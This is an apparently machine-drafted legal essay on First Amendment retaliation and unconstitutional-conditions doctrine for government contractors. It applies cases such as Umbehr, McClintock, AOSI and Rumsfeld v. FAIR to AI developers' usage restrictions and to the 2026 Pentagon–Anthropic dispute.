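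The Justice Department's *Brief for the United States as Amicus Curiae Supporting Respondent* reports that Commissioner Glen Heiser called Umbehr's articles offensive and suggested that the county's official newspaper should censor them. Another commissioner, George Spencer, complained that the contract gave Umbehr an "excuse to come into our meetings". In February 1990 the commissioners voted two to one to end the contract. The minutes don't mention Umbehr's criticism, only a remark by Spencer that the paperwork named officials who had since left office. The termination failed because the resolution cited the defunct 1981 contract. In January 1991 the commissioners voted again by the same margin and ended the contract. Umbehr soon signed separate contracts with five of his six cities, and in 1992 he sued.

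The trial judge assumed that the commissioners had retaliated but still ruled for them, reasoning that independent contractors lack the protection employees have. An appeals court disagreed. In the Supreme Court's *Board of Comm'rs, Wabaunsee County v. Umbehr* (1996), each side asked for a clear rule. The county wanted contractors to have no protection. It argued that a government cannot supervise a contractor's daily work and so needs to hire people it trusts, an argument similar to the Pentagon's later one about opaque AI models. Umbehr wanted contractors to have more protection than employees. He argued that a haulier does not share an office with the commissioners, so his opinions cannot spoil working relationships, and that nobody would mistake them for the county's.

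Justice Sandra Day O'Connor, writing for a majority of seven, thought that all of these arguments had some force and that Pickering balancing could accommodate them. Contractors would have the same kind of protection as employees, and judges would defer to the government's reasonable view of its interests as a customer. The county's rule, in her view, would have given officials "carte blanche" to punish contractors for their speech, and it would have made a constitutional right depend on whether state law called someone an employee or a contractor. But she also refused to treat the lost contract as if the county had fined Umbehr. Had it used its sovereign power against him as a citizen, it would have had to show that its action was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, a standard that governments seldom meet. (Judge Lin later held that the measures against Anthropic fell on that side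 of the line.)

In a 1995 brief supporting Umbehr, the federal government asked for a stronger rule than the one O'Connor adopted. Describing itself as the nation's largest single public purchaser, it argued that cancelling a contract because of views the contractor expressed publicly is presumptively unconstitutional, and that Pickering balancing suits only contractors whom officials supervise much as they do staff. Its lawyer in California was less definite thirty years later. A government may change its legal position, and neither statement binds a court, but the brief makes it hard to argue that the rule against retaliation is unworkable for federal purchasing.

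In *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr*, the justices assumed, as the trial judge had, that the county had retaliated against Umbehr, and they sent the case back so that he could try to prove it. Middle Tennessee State University's encyclopedia entry on the case gives the mistaken impression that they found the county had violated his rights.

### Scalia's dissent

Justice Antonin Scalia, joined by Justice Clarence Thomas, dissented sharply from the Supreme Court's ruling. He argued that American politicians had always steered contracts to their friends and that nobody had thought this violated the First Amendment. Legislatures had dealt with the abuses. All fifty states had competitive-bidding laws, and the federal purchasing rules ran to more than 5,000 pages because they made fine distinctions that a constitutional ban cannot make. He also argued that a public employee who loses a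 job loses a livelihood, while a contractor is usually a corporation that loses part of its business. Since nobody can predict how a judge will balance a company's speech against a county's interests, Scalia expected the new rule to produce endless lawsuits.

Scalia also objected in principle. The First Amendment protects people from being jailed for their opinions, but he doubted that it should spare them every disadvantage. His example was a racist organisation bidding to provide security guards for public housing. Under Pickering balancing, the government probably need not treat it like any other bidder, because an agency has an obvious interest in whether tenants can trust the guards, and an organisation's stated views bear directly on that. Scalia complained that the agency would have to litigate to find out whether it could reject the bid.

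Another of Scalia's examples is closer to the AI dispute. A mayor declines to give the contract for a new stadium to a company that opposed the bond issue to pay for it. "What else would you expect?" Scalia asked. Many people would feel the same if a defence department turned down a developer that campaigns against its AI policy. The comparison is imperfect because the mayor might reasonably doubt that an opponent of the stadium would build it enthusiastically, while the Pentagon had no similar reason to doubt Anthropic after two years of well-reviewed work.

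O'Connor answered that the old patronage practices were hardly an open tradition, since the politicians involved had usually denied them and some had broken the law. According to one of Scalia's sources, the practices had also mattered most in secretive fields "such as defense contracting". In its brief, the Justice Department had distinguished rewarding a political ally from silencing a critic, and nobody in the Kansas case claimed that the commissioners wanted to give the rubbish-collection contract to a friend. This distinction seems the better answer to Scalia's history, most of which concerns favours.

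### The tow-truck operator

On the same day, the Supreme Court decided *O'Hare Truck Service v. Northlake* (1996), which did concern political allegiance. The city of Northlake, Illinois, kept a list of towing companies to call, and O'Hare Truck Service had been on it for years. Its owner declined to contribute to the mayor's re-election campaign, and the city allegedly removed the company from the list. The justices held that a government may not coerce political support in this way without some justification beyond disliking a person's associations.

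The towing company in *O'Hare* had no promise of work and, as Scalia observed, could not have sued if the city had never called. But its place on the list was enough of a relationship for the Court to protect. A developer whose AI model appears in a government-wide purchasing catalogue may therefore have a claim if officials remove it for political reasons, even if no agency has yet placed an order.

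The justices also protected contractors' political affiliation more strongly than their speech. Officials who drop a contractor purely for its affiliation must show that the affiliation was a reasonable requirement for the work. When the contractor's own statements are part of the reason, judges instead balance the interests under Pickering. Scalia ridiculed the distinction, asking which rule covers a contractor who says "I am a Republican". An official who calls a developer "woke" and also complains about its chief executive's essays would raise the same difficulty.

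### Developers seeking a first contract

O'Connor ended the *Umbehr* opinion by leaving open whether the First Amendment protects a bidder with no existing government relationship. The justices did not need to decide this because Umbehr had lost an existing arrangement. Scalia thought it "not even believable" that they would keep limiting protection to existing relationships. The Court has not returned to the question since, and the appeals courts have given different answers.

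The Third Circuit ruled against the bidder in *McClintock v. Eichelberger* (1999). Jon McClintock's Pennsylvania marketing firm proposed to run a publicity campaign for a regional development commission. An advisory group unanimously chose the firm, and the commission's finance committee approved. Five members of the executive board then voted the contract down, allegedly because one of them, John Eichelberger, resented McClintock's work for politicians he opposed. McClintock pointed out that the commission had hired him for a seat-belt campaign in 1985 and his firm for the Olympic cycling trials in 1992, and had later bought promotional goods. The court regarded these as separate jobs, treated him as a new bidder for this contract, and held that new bidders had no claim.

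They ruled against McClintock because he had based his case on the supposed relationship, which did not exist. They would have ruled against him anyway, because they thought lower courts should be slow to interfere in contract awards and should leave any extension of *Umbehr* to the Supreme Court. They added that nobody could predict how a wider rule would affect political life.

Judge Jane Roth dissented, relying on *Rutan* (1990), in which the Supreme Court held that a state may not refuse to hire ordinary workers because of their party affiliation. She reasoned that if job applicants are protected, and contractors have the same protection as employees, then applicants for contracts are protected too. She accepted that a newcomer would find it harder to prove why officials had turned it away, but thought that was a matter for trial and not a reason to bar its claim.

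Seven years later the Fifth Circuit, which covers Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, reached Roth's conclusion, also by reading *Umbehr* together with *Rutan*. The city of Lubbock had rejected a bid from a construction company that had never worked for it, allegedly in retaliation for the company's speech. The Fifth Circuit (2006) let the claim go ahead. According to *Potential First Amendment Protections for Disgruntled Bidders*, a survey by the law firm Miller Nash, a federal trial judge in Arkansas took the same view in *Heritage Constructors* (2008), though that bidder lost on other grounds and the Eighth Circuit affirmed.

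Roth's reading seems logically stronger. Officials who would refuse to renew a critic's contract have the same motive to refuse a critic's first bid, and it is hard to see why the Constitution should forbid one and permit the other. But the Third Circuit's caution has a practical basis, because a government may have dozens of losing bidders for every contract it ends early, and any of them might have criticised an official.

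Because of the split, an AI developer's rights depend partly on where it is. Suppose a state agency rejects a start-up's first bid, and an official writes in an email that it did so because of the founder's articles on police surveillance. The start-up could sue in Texas, but in Pennsylvania *McClintock* would defeat the claim, even with the email. California is in the Ninth Circuit, and Judge Lin's list of that court's contractor cases includes one about a refusal to award contracts and another about a policy of no longer patronising a business. A developer there probably doesn't need to show that officials cancelled an existing contract, but both businesses in those cases had dealt with the government before.

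*McClintock* could also apply to a developer that considers itself an established supplier. A developer that had run a pilot project for a city's parks department and then bid for unrelated work with its police would be in a position much like McClintock's. Anthropic was better placed because it already had an agreement running in 2026.

The Lubbock company won the right to sue but did not get the contract. It lost its second appeal in 2009, and summaries of the ruling differ on why. FindLaw's *Oscar Renda Contracting Inc. v. Lubbock* (2009) attributes the loss to the fact that not every construction dispute with a government is a matter of public concern. Miller Nash reports that the company could not prove that an earlier lawsuit it had filed caused the rejection.

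Unsettled law also protects the officials involved. When a contractor sues a state or local official personally for damages, the official has immunity unless the law was clearly established at the time. Umbehr's personal claims against the commissioners failed for that reason. In *Zaloga v. Borough of Moosic* (2016), the Third Circuit gave immunity to a local official whom a prison health contractor had accused of trying to block its contract renewal, which the county had granted anyway. A first-time bidder in a state where no appeals court has ruled would probably face the same obstacle.

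### What each side has to prove

A contractor that brings a retaliation claim has to prove three things:

1. It spoke on a matter of public concern.
2. The government then did something harmful enough to deter a person of ordinary firmness from speaking again.
3. The speech was a substantial or motivating factor in what the government did. Hostile remarks and suspicious timing help to prove this, but it is not enough that the criticism came before the harm.

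If the contractor succeeds, the government can still win in either of two ways:

- It can show that it would probably have done the same thing without the speech, given what its officials knew and believed, and the policies they had, at the time.
- It can show that its legitimate interests as a customer outweigh the contractor's interest in speaking. Judges defer to its reasonable view of those interests.

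A government that fails on both counts may still owe little. In choosing the remedy, a court can consider facts officials discovered later that would have led them to end the contract anyway, as well as replacement work such as Umbehr's five new contracts.

Several contractors have lost their cases because their speech was about their own business. In *Heritage Constructors* the bidder had demanded arbitration over payment for an earlier project. *Curtis Herman, et al v. Steven Harman, et al* concerned firms that cleaned up a leak at a Pennsylvania petrol station and then lost their work for a state fund. The firms were subcontractors, as AI developers that sell through a larger company's platform often are, but they lost because their speech had not addressed a matter of public concern. In *Memorandum re: Defendant's Motion for Summary Judgment*, Judge Baylson rejected a similar claim by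 an education group that had protested against the Philadelphia school district's procurement practices.

An argument about whether police should use AI to watch citizens is a matter of public concern. A developer that complains about late payment, or says a rival won unfairly, has a much weaker case. Most disputes will probably involve both kinds of speech.

### Two developers that refuse the same term

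A hypothetical city police department uses Alder's AI model to search case files and Birch's to transcribe interviews. Both contracts come up for renewal every year, and both forbid the department to use the model to track people who attend political protests. The department decides that every AI contract must contain an "all lawful uses" term. Alder declines in a two-line email and says nothing more. Birch sends the same email, and then its chief executive writes newspaper articles, testifies to the city council and buys advertisements accusing the police of planning to monitor dissent.

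The department lets both contracts lapse. Birch spoke on a matter of public concern and lost its contract, and it may find a message in which a police chief complains angrily about the advertisements. Its retaliation claim will probably still fail. The department's best evidence is that Alder refused the same term, kept quiet, and lost its contract on the same day. Alder has no retaliation claim, since it said nothing that the department could have retaliated against.

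Now suppose the department lets both contracts lapse but also bars Birch from all city work for five years and writes to the city's other suppliers, warning them not to work with Birch. Birch still cannot recover the transcription work, because it would have lost that work anyway for refusing the term. It has a good claim against the ban and the letters, because Alder faced neither and Birch's campaign is the obvious difference between them. The department could reply that it no longer trusts Birch, but it would need to explain how newspaper articles make transcription software unreliable. It could easily explain its distrust if Birch had published confidential details of police operations.

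Birch's case would be stronger still if the department had quietly renewed Alder's contract with the restriction in it. The department would then have difficulty blaming Birch's refusal to drop the restriction, since it had accepted the same refusal from Alder.

Finally, suppose that the department bars both companies from city work for five years, under a policy it would have applied to anyone who refused. Birch probably loses a retaliation claim, because its campaign did not affect the decision. Alder has suffered a heavy penalty for a two-line email and still has no retaliation claim, though it might have a claim under the city's purchasing rules or the constitutional guarantee of fair procedure. In every version, the doctrine protects Birch's campaign but neither company's refusal.

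Real cases seldom include a company that refused the same terms silently. Hegseth told Anthropic that other vendors had never raised its concerns, so there was no such company to compare it with. The two courts in 2026 disagreed about how the Pentagon would have treated one.

### Whether the rule rewards publicity

Critics of this rule can fairly say that it gives developers an odd incentive. Alder refused, kept the negotiations private and accepted the consequences, as many customers would like a supplier to do. Birch embarrassed its customer and may be able to sue. A developer's lawyer might therefore advise it to publish an essay before refusing anything, so that whatever the government does next looks like retaliation. Scalia warned in his dissent that companies would use such suits to harass officials and fight commercial rivals. Even a weak suit can be expensive to defend, because judges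 often cannot determine an official's motive without a search of emails and testimony from witnesses.

Part of the answer is that, under *Mt. Healthy*, Birch recovers only for harm that its speech caused, so a government that treats public and quiet refusals alike has little risk of liability. Contractors also lose these cases often enough that publicizing a refusal seems a poor way to protect a contract. And Umbehr's newspaper columns had some value to the people of Wabaunsee County, who learned that their commissioners were breaking the open-meetings law.

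Protection does not strictly depend on publicity either. In *Umbehr* the justices noted that public employees are protected when they criticise their employer's policies privately as well as publicly. If Alder's email had explained that tracking protesters would frighten people out of lawful politics, and the police chief had barred the company because of that explanation, Alder would have grounds to sue. A developer can therefore keep a negotiation confidential and still put its reasons in writing, as Amodei did in his emails to Michael.

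A ban on punishing critics does not help a developer that loses its contract only because it refused to drop its usage restrictions, however well it explains the refusal. Its lawyers would have to argue that the government had no right to demand the change. The Supreme Court accepted a similar argument in 2013, in a case about the conditions on a federal grant.

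## The view that the condition itself can be unconstitutional

Alder, the hypothetical developer that turned down an "all lawful uses" term in a two-line email, had no retaliation claim because it had said nothing for the police department to punish. A bolder argument might still help it, which is that there are some terms no government may attach to its money. If that is right and the department demanded such a term, Alder could sue over the demand itself, even if it had criticised no one and could not prove that an official wanted to punish it.

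Lawyers call this the unconstitutional conditions doctrine. *Perry* and *Umbehr* applied it to people who had already spoken. It is harder to apply to a term about what a company will do or say in the future, because every contract limits the parties and a supplier can usually refuse terms it dislikes. The most useful precedent for a developer in Alder's position is a case about AIDS charities.

### The pledge against prostitution

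In the Leadership Act of 2003, Congress authorised billions of dollars to fight HIV/AIDS abroad, much of it through private organisations, and attached two conditions. Recipients could not use the money to promote or advocate prostitution or sex trafficking, and they had to have "a policy explicitly opposing" both. Congress exempted the World Health Organization, the United Nations agencies and two other international bodies from the second condition. All other recipients had to state in the award document that they opposed prostitution and sex trafficking.

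The Alliance for Open Society International and Pathfinder International sued in 2005. They belonged to a group of American organisations that worked on drug injection in Central Asia, mother-to-child transmission of HIV in Kenya and safer sex in India. They did not promote prostitution, but they did not want to denounce it publicly because doing so might offend some host governments and make it harder to work with prostitutes. They also feared having to censor what they said at privately funded conferences.

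In *Agency for International Development v. Alliance for Open Society International, Inc.* (*AOSI*, 2013), the Supreme Court struck down the pledge by six votes to two, with Justice Elena Kagan taking no part. Chief Justice John Roberts started from the rule that an organisation that objects to a condition on federal money should normally decline the money. But he separated conditions that specify what Congress wants to pay for from conditions that use the money to regulate speech "outside the contours of the program itself".

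The government conceded that the ban on spending was enough to stop federal money from going to purposes Congress disapproved of. Roberts therefore concluded that the pledge did something more, which was to dictate the organisation's own opinion. A charity could not oppose prostitution while spending federal money and then claim to be neutral "on its own time and dime". The government had gone beyond defining its programme to "defining the recipient".

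While the case was pending, the government issued guidelines that let a charity work with a separate affiliate, so that one could take the pledge and the other could speak freely. Roberts thought this did not help a charity that objected to professing a belief. If the affiliate was distinct, its speech was not the charity's, and if the two were closely identified, the charity would look hypocritical. The government also argued that its grants would free up private money for promoting prostitution, but Roberts replied that it had offered no evidence of this.

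### Conditions inside and outside a programme

The distinction came from older cases about federal money. In 1983 the Supreme Court let Congress deny a tax exemption to charities that did substantial lobbying, because a charity could still lobby through a sister organisation with separate funds. A year later it struck down a law barring public broadcasters with federal grants from airing editorials. Under that law, a station that got one percent of its budget from federal grants could not use the rest to pay for editorials.

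*Rust v. Sullivan* (1991) is the government's best precedent. Title X, the federal family-planning programme, paid clinics for contraception and related services but not for abortion. Regulations barred staff in a funded project from counselling patients about abortion, referring them for one or advocating it. The justices upheld the rules, 5–4. The condition restricted only the project, because a clinic could still do all of those things with other money if it kept that work physically and financially separate.

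Ten years later the government lost a case in which the condition did apply to the work it was paying for. Congress funds civil legal aid for poor people, and in 1996 it barred the funded lawyers from challenging the validity of welfare laws, even if a client's claim depended on it. In *Legal Services Corp. v. Velazquez* (2001), also decided 5–4, Justice Anthony Kennedy reasoned that the doctors in *Rust* had conveyed the government's own message, whereas a legal-aid lawyer speaks for the client, often against the government. Congress could not pay for lawyers and then distort their normal work to shield its own laws from challenge.

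*Restrictions on the Speech of Recipients of Federal Funds* (Congressional Research Service, 2013), written two weeks after *AOSI*, summarises the rule that the government has wide latitude over speech within a federal programme but may not control speech outside it. *Velazquez* is an exception for speech within a programme. The limit on controlling outside speech depends on where the programme ends, and Roberts admitted that this line "is hardly clear", because officials can always describe a programme so that it includes the condition they want. He quoted a warning from *Velazquez* that Congress can't always recast a condition as part of a programme's definition, but he gave no general method for telling when it has done so.

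### Scalia's dissent and the 2020 sequel

Justice Antonin Scalia, joined by Justice Clarence Thomas, dissented from Roberts's opinion. He argued that the pledge was a sensible way to choose helpers, because governments take sides all the time and may hire people who believe in what they are doing. A programme to encourage healthy eating, he wrote, need not employ the "American Gourmet Society", which has nothing against healthy food but does not insist on it. Scalia also argued that nobody was forcing the charities to say anything, because they could turn down the money. He called the pledge "the reasonable price of admission" to a limited programme.

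Scalia also objected that Roberts's rule could not be limited to pledges. Officials often prefer one applicant to another because of its outlook, and he saw no constitutional difference between doing that and openly demanding the outlook. Roberts answered that the government had admitted wanting recipients to *adopt* its position, and that the case did not concern the government's freedom to work with groups that already agreed. So if the Pentagon prefers a developer that has never restricted military use, the losing bidder has little basis for a challenge under *AOSI*. It might have one if the Pentagon had demanded that it change its position.

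The charities often worked abroad through legally separate foreign affiliates that shared their names and logos, and the government still required those affiliates to take the pledge. In 2020 the case returned to the Supreme Court, which allowed this, 5–3. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that foreign organisations operating abroad have no First Amendment rights, and that American charities could not extend their own rights to them. Justice Stephen Breyer, in dissent, thought the majority had focused on the wrong question, since the public would associate the American charities with a government opinion they did not hold.

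The second *AOSI* decision matters to an AI company that sells through several legal entities. A French developer could not use the first decision to defend terms that its Paris company sets for customers in Europe, though an American subsidiary would have rights of its own. If an American developer licensed its models through a foreign affiliate, the government might be able to put conditions on the affiliate that it could not put on the parent.

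### Harvard's research grants

The largest recent test of the doctrine concerns Harvard. In April 2025 the Trump administration demanded changes to the university's governance and academic practices and, when Harvard refused, froze more than $2.2 billion in research grants, according to the American Council on Education's *ACE, Higher Ed Associations Back Harvard University in Appeal*. The administration wanted Harvard to adopt governance structures it approved and to promote conservative viewpoints on campus, according to *President and Fellows of Harvard College* (Hauss, Neily and Berry 2026), the Cato Institute's summary of its brief in the case.

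Judge Allison Burroughs ruled for Harvard in September 2025, finding retaliation, unconstitutional conditions and unconstitutional coercion. Casey and Thanawala (2026) report in *Appeals court weighs judge's authority to restore Trump administration funding cuts* that the government said it was responding to antisemitism, but the judge found that the research that lost funding had little connection to discrimination against Jews. Harvard's case is easier than most because the demands reached far beyond the purpose of the grants, into matters such as how the university is governed.

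Burroughs also treated refusing the conditions as protected conduct. She found that the government had retaliated against Harvard for rejecting viewpoint-based conditions and for going to court, according to *President and Fellows of Harvard College* (2025), a case summary from Columbia University's Global Freedom of Expression. On that reasoning, if the term Alder refused was unconstitutional, the two-line email would be protected too, and Alder's silence would not matter.

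Harvard University (2026) defended both grounds, retaliation and viewpoint-based conditions, separately in its appeal brief. The First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, heard the case on 5 October. The government's lawyer, Michael Velchik, told the judges there was "no First Amendment right to money", according to The Harvard Crimson's *Trump Administration Asks First Circuit to Reinstate Harvard Funding Cuts* (2026). His main argument was about jurisdiction. He said Harvard was really complaining about broken contracts, so its case belonged in the Court of Federal Claims, a specialist court for money claims against the government.

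That argument matters to AI developers because it would work even better against a company holding an ordinary contract. Harvard's lawyer, Paul Clement, replied that only a district court could order the government to stop withholding funds in retaliation, and that a retaliation claim does not depend on a contract's terms. The three judges seemed sceptical of the government's position, but they had not ruled by early December.

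### Certifications and the move from grants to purchases

*Rust*, *Velazquez* and *AOSI* all concerned subsidies. A grant supports an organisation's own work that the government wants done, while a purchase gets the government something for its own use. A buyer that specifies a product is defining what it will pay for, so almost any specification falls inside the "programme". The test could also differ. Under *AOSI*, a court does not weigh the government's reasons once it finds that a condition on speech reaches outside the programme, whereas it does weigh them under the Pickering balancing that *Umbehr* extended to contractors.

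It would still be odd if the doctrine did not apply to purchases at all. Even Scalia assumed in his *AOSI* dissent that his narrower principle would not let the government bar people from "bidding on defense contracts" for refusing to denounce prostitution. An order President Trump signed in January 2025 has given courts a chance to consider grants and purchases together. It requires every agency to include in "every contract or grant award" a certification that the recipient runs no diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) programmes that violate federal antidiscrimination law. A false certification can bring heavy civil penalties.

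The Fourth Circuit, which covers Maryland, Virginia and nearby states, lifted an injunction against the certification on 6 February 2026. The U.S. Department of Justice attached the opinion to its *Defendants Notice of Supplemental Authority* (2026) in a similar case. Chief Judge Albert Diaz wrote that recipients had to certify only that they obeyed the law, and that nobody has a First Amendment right to break antidiscrimination law. The certification covered all of a recipient's programmes, including those without federal funding. The judges said this gave them "some pause, but not enough".

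Diaz did not separate contractors from grant recipients. He relied on *AOSI* in a footnote about another part of the President's DEI orders, which told agencies to end "equity-related" grants and contracts. The government's lawyers had confirmed that the government would apply it only to federally funded work. Diaz wrote that using it against an organisation whose employee put pronouns in an email signature would raise a First Amendment issue. Because the plaintiffs had challenged the orders as a whole, the ruling still lets a recipient sue if it loses money over a particular lawful programme.

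Judge Matthew Kennelly, a federal judge in Chicago, had taken the other view. In April 2025 he barred the Labor Department from requiring the certification, in a suit by a charity that trains women for skilled trades, and in October he refused to limit the order to that charity, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Chicago Women in Trades v. Trump*. Kennelly focused on the word "promoting" in the certification. He wrote that the First Amendment protects people who argue for breaking a law, short of incitement, in a passage that appears in Nonprofit Issues' *IL Court requires funding for women in trades*. Diaz had read the same wording as covering only the running of illegal programmes.

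The Seventh Circuit heard the government's appeal on 30 January 2026. The judges criticised the government most for never defining the difference between lawful and unlawful DEI, according to the National Law Review's *Still No Answers* (2026). The court had not announced a decision by early December. In November, Seventh Circuit judges hearing a different case seemed to doubt that cuts to an Illinois charity's education grants were viewpoint discrimination, Law360 reported in *7th Circ. Wary Of Reviving Bid To Block DEI Grant Cuts*.

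The ruling closest to a pure purchasing case favored the government. In June 2026, a coalition complained that a separate order on contractors' DEI activities had put them in "an impossible bind" (Shumway, 2026, *Coalition requests judge halt Trump's anti-DEI contractor order*). That autumn, a federal judge in Maryland refused to block an order requiring contractors to disavow "racially discriminatory DEI activities", finding that its critics had not shown a likely free-speech violation (Law360, *Groups Can't Freeze Order Mandating Contractor DEI Rule*). The ruling was preliminary, so the challengers may still win.

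Under the certification cases, a government can more easily defend an AI contract condition that refers only to existing law. An "all lawful uses" term is only partly comparable to the certification, because it requires a developer to give up a restriction it is entitled to write into its contracts, whereas the certification requires a recipient to give up nothing that the law allows.

### Four demands on one developer

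Suppose that the police department could make any of four demands before renewing Alder's contract, with its ban on tracking protesters:

1. Alder drops the restriction on the department's own use.
2. Alder supplies a retrained model, for the department only, that no longer refuses requests to track protesters.
3. Alder drops the restriction for every customer, including newspapers, universities and other cities.
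4. Alder stops arguing in public for restrictions of this kind.

Alder can rely on *AOSI* only if the government would violate the First Amendment by imposing the same demand as a direct order. In 2006 the justices upheld a law that withheld federal money from universities that shut out military recruiters, reasoning that Congress could have ordered the universities to let them in. Whether a usage restriction or a model's training counts as speech is disputed, but the rest of this example assumes that it does.

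*Dropping the restriction on the department's own use* affects only what the police do with a tool they are paying for. Alder can still forbid everyone else to track protesters, and it can publicly condemn the police's plans. The charities in *AOSI* had no such freedom, because their pledge was a statement of what they believed. Alder might reasonably feel complicit, but supplying a tool for a purpose is different from professing to approve of it. Roberts thought that someone who objects to this kind of condition should decline the money, so *AOSI* gives Alder almost no support.

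*Supplying a retrained model* would require more of Alder, because its engineers would have to produce training examples in which the model does what they think it should refuse to do. If those examples are speech, Alder can say that the city is making it speak. But under *Rust* a government can pay for the message it wants in a separate project, and a model that runs only on police systems is about as separate as a Title X clinic with its own premises and accounts. In 2003 the Supreme Court also allowed Congress to require public libraries that wanted federal help with internet access to install filtering software. So *AOSI* would probably not help Alder here either, though a direct claim of compelled speech might have a better chance.

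*Velazquez* could change the answer for some products. If a city bought an AI assistant for its legal-aid lawyers and insisted on retraining it to leave out every argument against the city's own ordinances, the condition would fall inside the programme and closely resemble the one the Court struck down in that case. The lawyers and their clients would probably have a better claim than the developer, because the omitted arguments would be theirs. The same reasoning does not extend to a police department that buys AI to search its own files, because the department is not paying for anyone's independent speech.

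*Dropping the restriction for every customer* goes well beyond the department's purchase of one licence, because it would also rewrite Alder's licences with newspapers and universities. Congress once similarly used a small share of a station's budget to control all of its editorials. Alder should be able to rely on *AOSI* here. The department might say that it uses the ordinary commercial product and needs one set of terms, since a restriction aimed at others could end up in the version that the police use. That would be a fair worry about a product with a single worldwide version, but a separate licence for the police would solve it with less burden on Alder. The department might also describe its programme as giving police everywhere unrestricted AI, and a judge would then have to decide whether this was a real purpose or one invented to fit the condition.

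*Stopping the advocacy* is the easiest of the four for Alder to challenge. A company's articles and testimony are clearly speech, and the department does not pay for them. If Alder loses the contract for refusing to promise silence, it can challenge that requirement even if it has not written anything yet, whereas a retaliation claim would need some speech or refusal that the department had punished. The department could still ask Alder to keep police operations confidential and not to use the department's name in its campaigns, because those limits protect the work it is buying.

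### What the Pentagon asked for

The Pentagon's demand to Anthropic was closest to a condition that the company drop its restriction on the department's own use. It did not change Anthropic's terms for banks or hospitals, require Amodei to stop writing essays, or oblige the company to announce that mass surveillance was acceptable. Amodei could have signed on 27 February and continued to voice all his objections.

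Part of the demand may have reached beyond what the Pentagon was buying, because the term also covered the Pentagon's contractors and subcontractors. If they could use Claude without limits in their work for other customers, an aircraft manufacturer that also sells to airlines might have had an unrestricted model for its civilian business. The more natural reading is that the term covered only work for the Pentagon, and nobody seems to have emphasized the wider reading.

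Anthropic's lawyers evidently saw little in this argument. Anthropic's *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), filed in the D.C. Circuit in April, lists several pages of authorities, and *AOSI* is not among them. The omission may have been tactical, since a company trying to look like a reasonable supplier had good reason not to tell judges that the military's purchasing terms were unconstitutional. But a strong argument would have been an obvious second line of attack.

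Some of Anthropic's supporters went further. In a June brief to Judge Lin, filed with the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Cato Institute and others, the free-speech group Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE, 2026) argued that the Pentagon had asked Anthropic "to sacrifice its freedom of expression" by removing constraints on what Claude can be made to say, analyse and refuse. The groups argued that Anthropic had to change its point of view or face the designation. They did not cite *AOSI* either, but they did cite the wartime case on schoolchildren and the flag salute that Roberts quoted at the end of his opinion.

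The groups' description fits a demand for retraining better than it fits the Pentagon's actual demand. Anthropic could have dropped its two contractual limits without changing Claude's training. If the Pentagon had then complained that the model still refused certain tasks and insisted on a new version, the groups' argument would have been stronger, provided that a court accepted their premise that a developer's design choices are a form of expression.

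## Whether usage restrictions and model behaviour count as speech

A developer opposed to mass surveillance can publish an essay against it, prohibit it in contracts, or train its model to refuse to help with it. The essay is plainly speech. The contract clause also consists of words, but so does a lease that forbids smoking, and few people would call that rule an opinion. The trained refusal is harder to classify because it reaches the user as sentences that no employee wrote. If only the essay counts as speech, the government can ask a developer to give up the clause or the refusal as freely as it can ask for a lower price.

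### What the two courts protected

Both courts that ruled on the Pentagon dispute protected Anthropic's advocacy. Judge Katsas wrote for the D.C. Circuit that the First Amendment "squarely protects" what the company says about the safe use of AI (quoted in Reason's *Anthropic’s “Supply Chain Risk” Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree*, 2026).

The government argued to Judge Lin that the case involved no speech or expressive conduct, because nothing connected to a contract negotiation could qualify. She disagreed, relying on *Janus* (2018), in which the Supreme Court treated a union's positions in bargaining with a state as speech on matters of great public concern. She also cited *Vullo* (2024), a case about a New York official accused of pressing insurers to drop the National Rifle Association. The justices in that case refused to treat the pressure as only a matter of business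 relationships.

Judge Lin gave private statements more protection in her second ruling than in her first. Techdirt's *Hegseth's War On Anthropic Encounters The First Amendment* shows that in March she declined to decide whether the First Amendment covers private contract negotiations on their own. By August, her court, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, was counting as protected speech what Anthropic had told the Pentagon "privately and publicly" about its limits and the reasons for them. That helps a developer that explains its limits only by email. But Anthropic had also spoken in public, so Judge Lin could have reached the same result without the private statements, and another judge might give that part of her ruling little weight.

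The judge's ruling covers Anthropic's statements about its usage limits, but she did not decide whether the limits themselves were expression. In a footnote, she also left undecided the company's separate claim of content and viewpoint discrimination, meaning that the government treated it worse because of the subject or opinion it expressed. Deciding that claim might have required her to say which of Anthropic's choices were speech.

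In the D.C. Circuit, Anthropic argued that its refusal was protected too. Its lawyers conceded that a contractor cannot make the government accept its preferred terms. But they argued that even if the company's negotiating stance was conduct, it was meant to send a message, like the flag-burning that the Supreme Court protected in *Texas v. Johnson* (1989). They added that Hegseth had evidently understood the message, since he complained of "sanctimonious rhetoric".

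Katsas rejected the First Amendment claim on the ground that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term. He did not discuss the comparison with flag-burning in that passage. His reasoning works only if refusing a term is not itself protected speech, since otherwise his finding would have proved Anthropic's case. So the D.C. Circuit seems to have decided by implication that the refusal was not protected speech. Judge Henderson, who dissented, did not address the First Amendment claim because she thought the statute did not authorise the designation.

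Neither judge's First Amendment reasoning depended on how Anthropic trained Claude. The two disputed limits were purely contractual, so neither judge had to decide whether a model's trained behaviour is speech.

### Refusing a use as conduct

The Justice Department argued from the start that refusing a contract term is not speech. In a March filing in California, it called the refusal "conduct, not protected speech", according to RTÉ. It warned that if the refusal counted as speech, the First Amendment would cover every commercial transaction, because every sale tells the customer something about the product (QOSHE, *Trump administration argues Pentagon's Anthropic ban is justified, lawful*, 2026, a copy of a story in The Hill).

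Michael Dorf, a constitutional scholar at Cornell who thought Anthropic's stance "principled, even noble", also concluded that its refusal was not speech. In Dorf on Law's *Is the Government Punishing Anthropic for Speech?* (2026), he imagined a company that sells humane animal traps to the National Park Service on condition that the service uses them only to relocate wolves and coyotes. The service asks for a contract that allows any lawful use, and the company refuses because it suspects the service means to kill the animals to please ranchers. The government then penalises the company. Dorf considers this retaliation for refusing to take part in something the company thinks wrong. The company's beliefs explain the refusal, and it may issue a statement about them, but he argues that neither makes the refusal speech.

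The Supreme Court took a similar approach in *Rumsfeld v. FAIR* (2006), which concerned a law withholding federal money from universities that shut out military recruiters. A group of law schools objected to the recruiters because the armed forces then excluded openly gay people, and argued that hosting them forced the schools to send a message they rejected. Chief Justice Roberts wrote for a unanimous court that the law governed what the schools did and left them free to say whatever they liked about military policy. The schools might have to send emails announcing a recruiter's visit, but the court considered this incidental to letting recruiters in.

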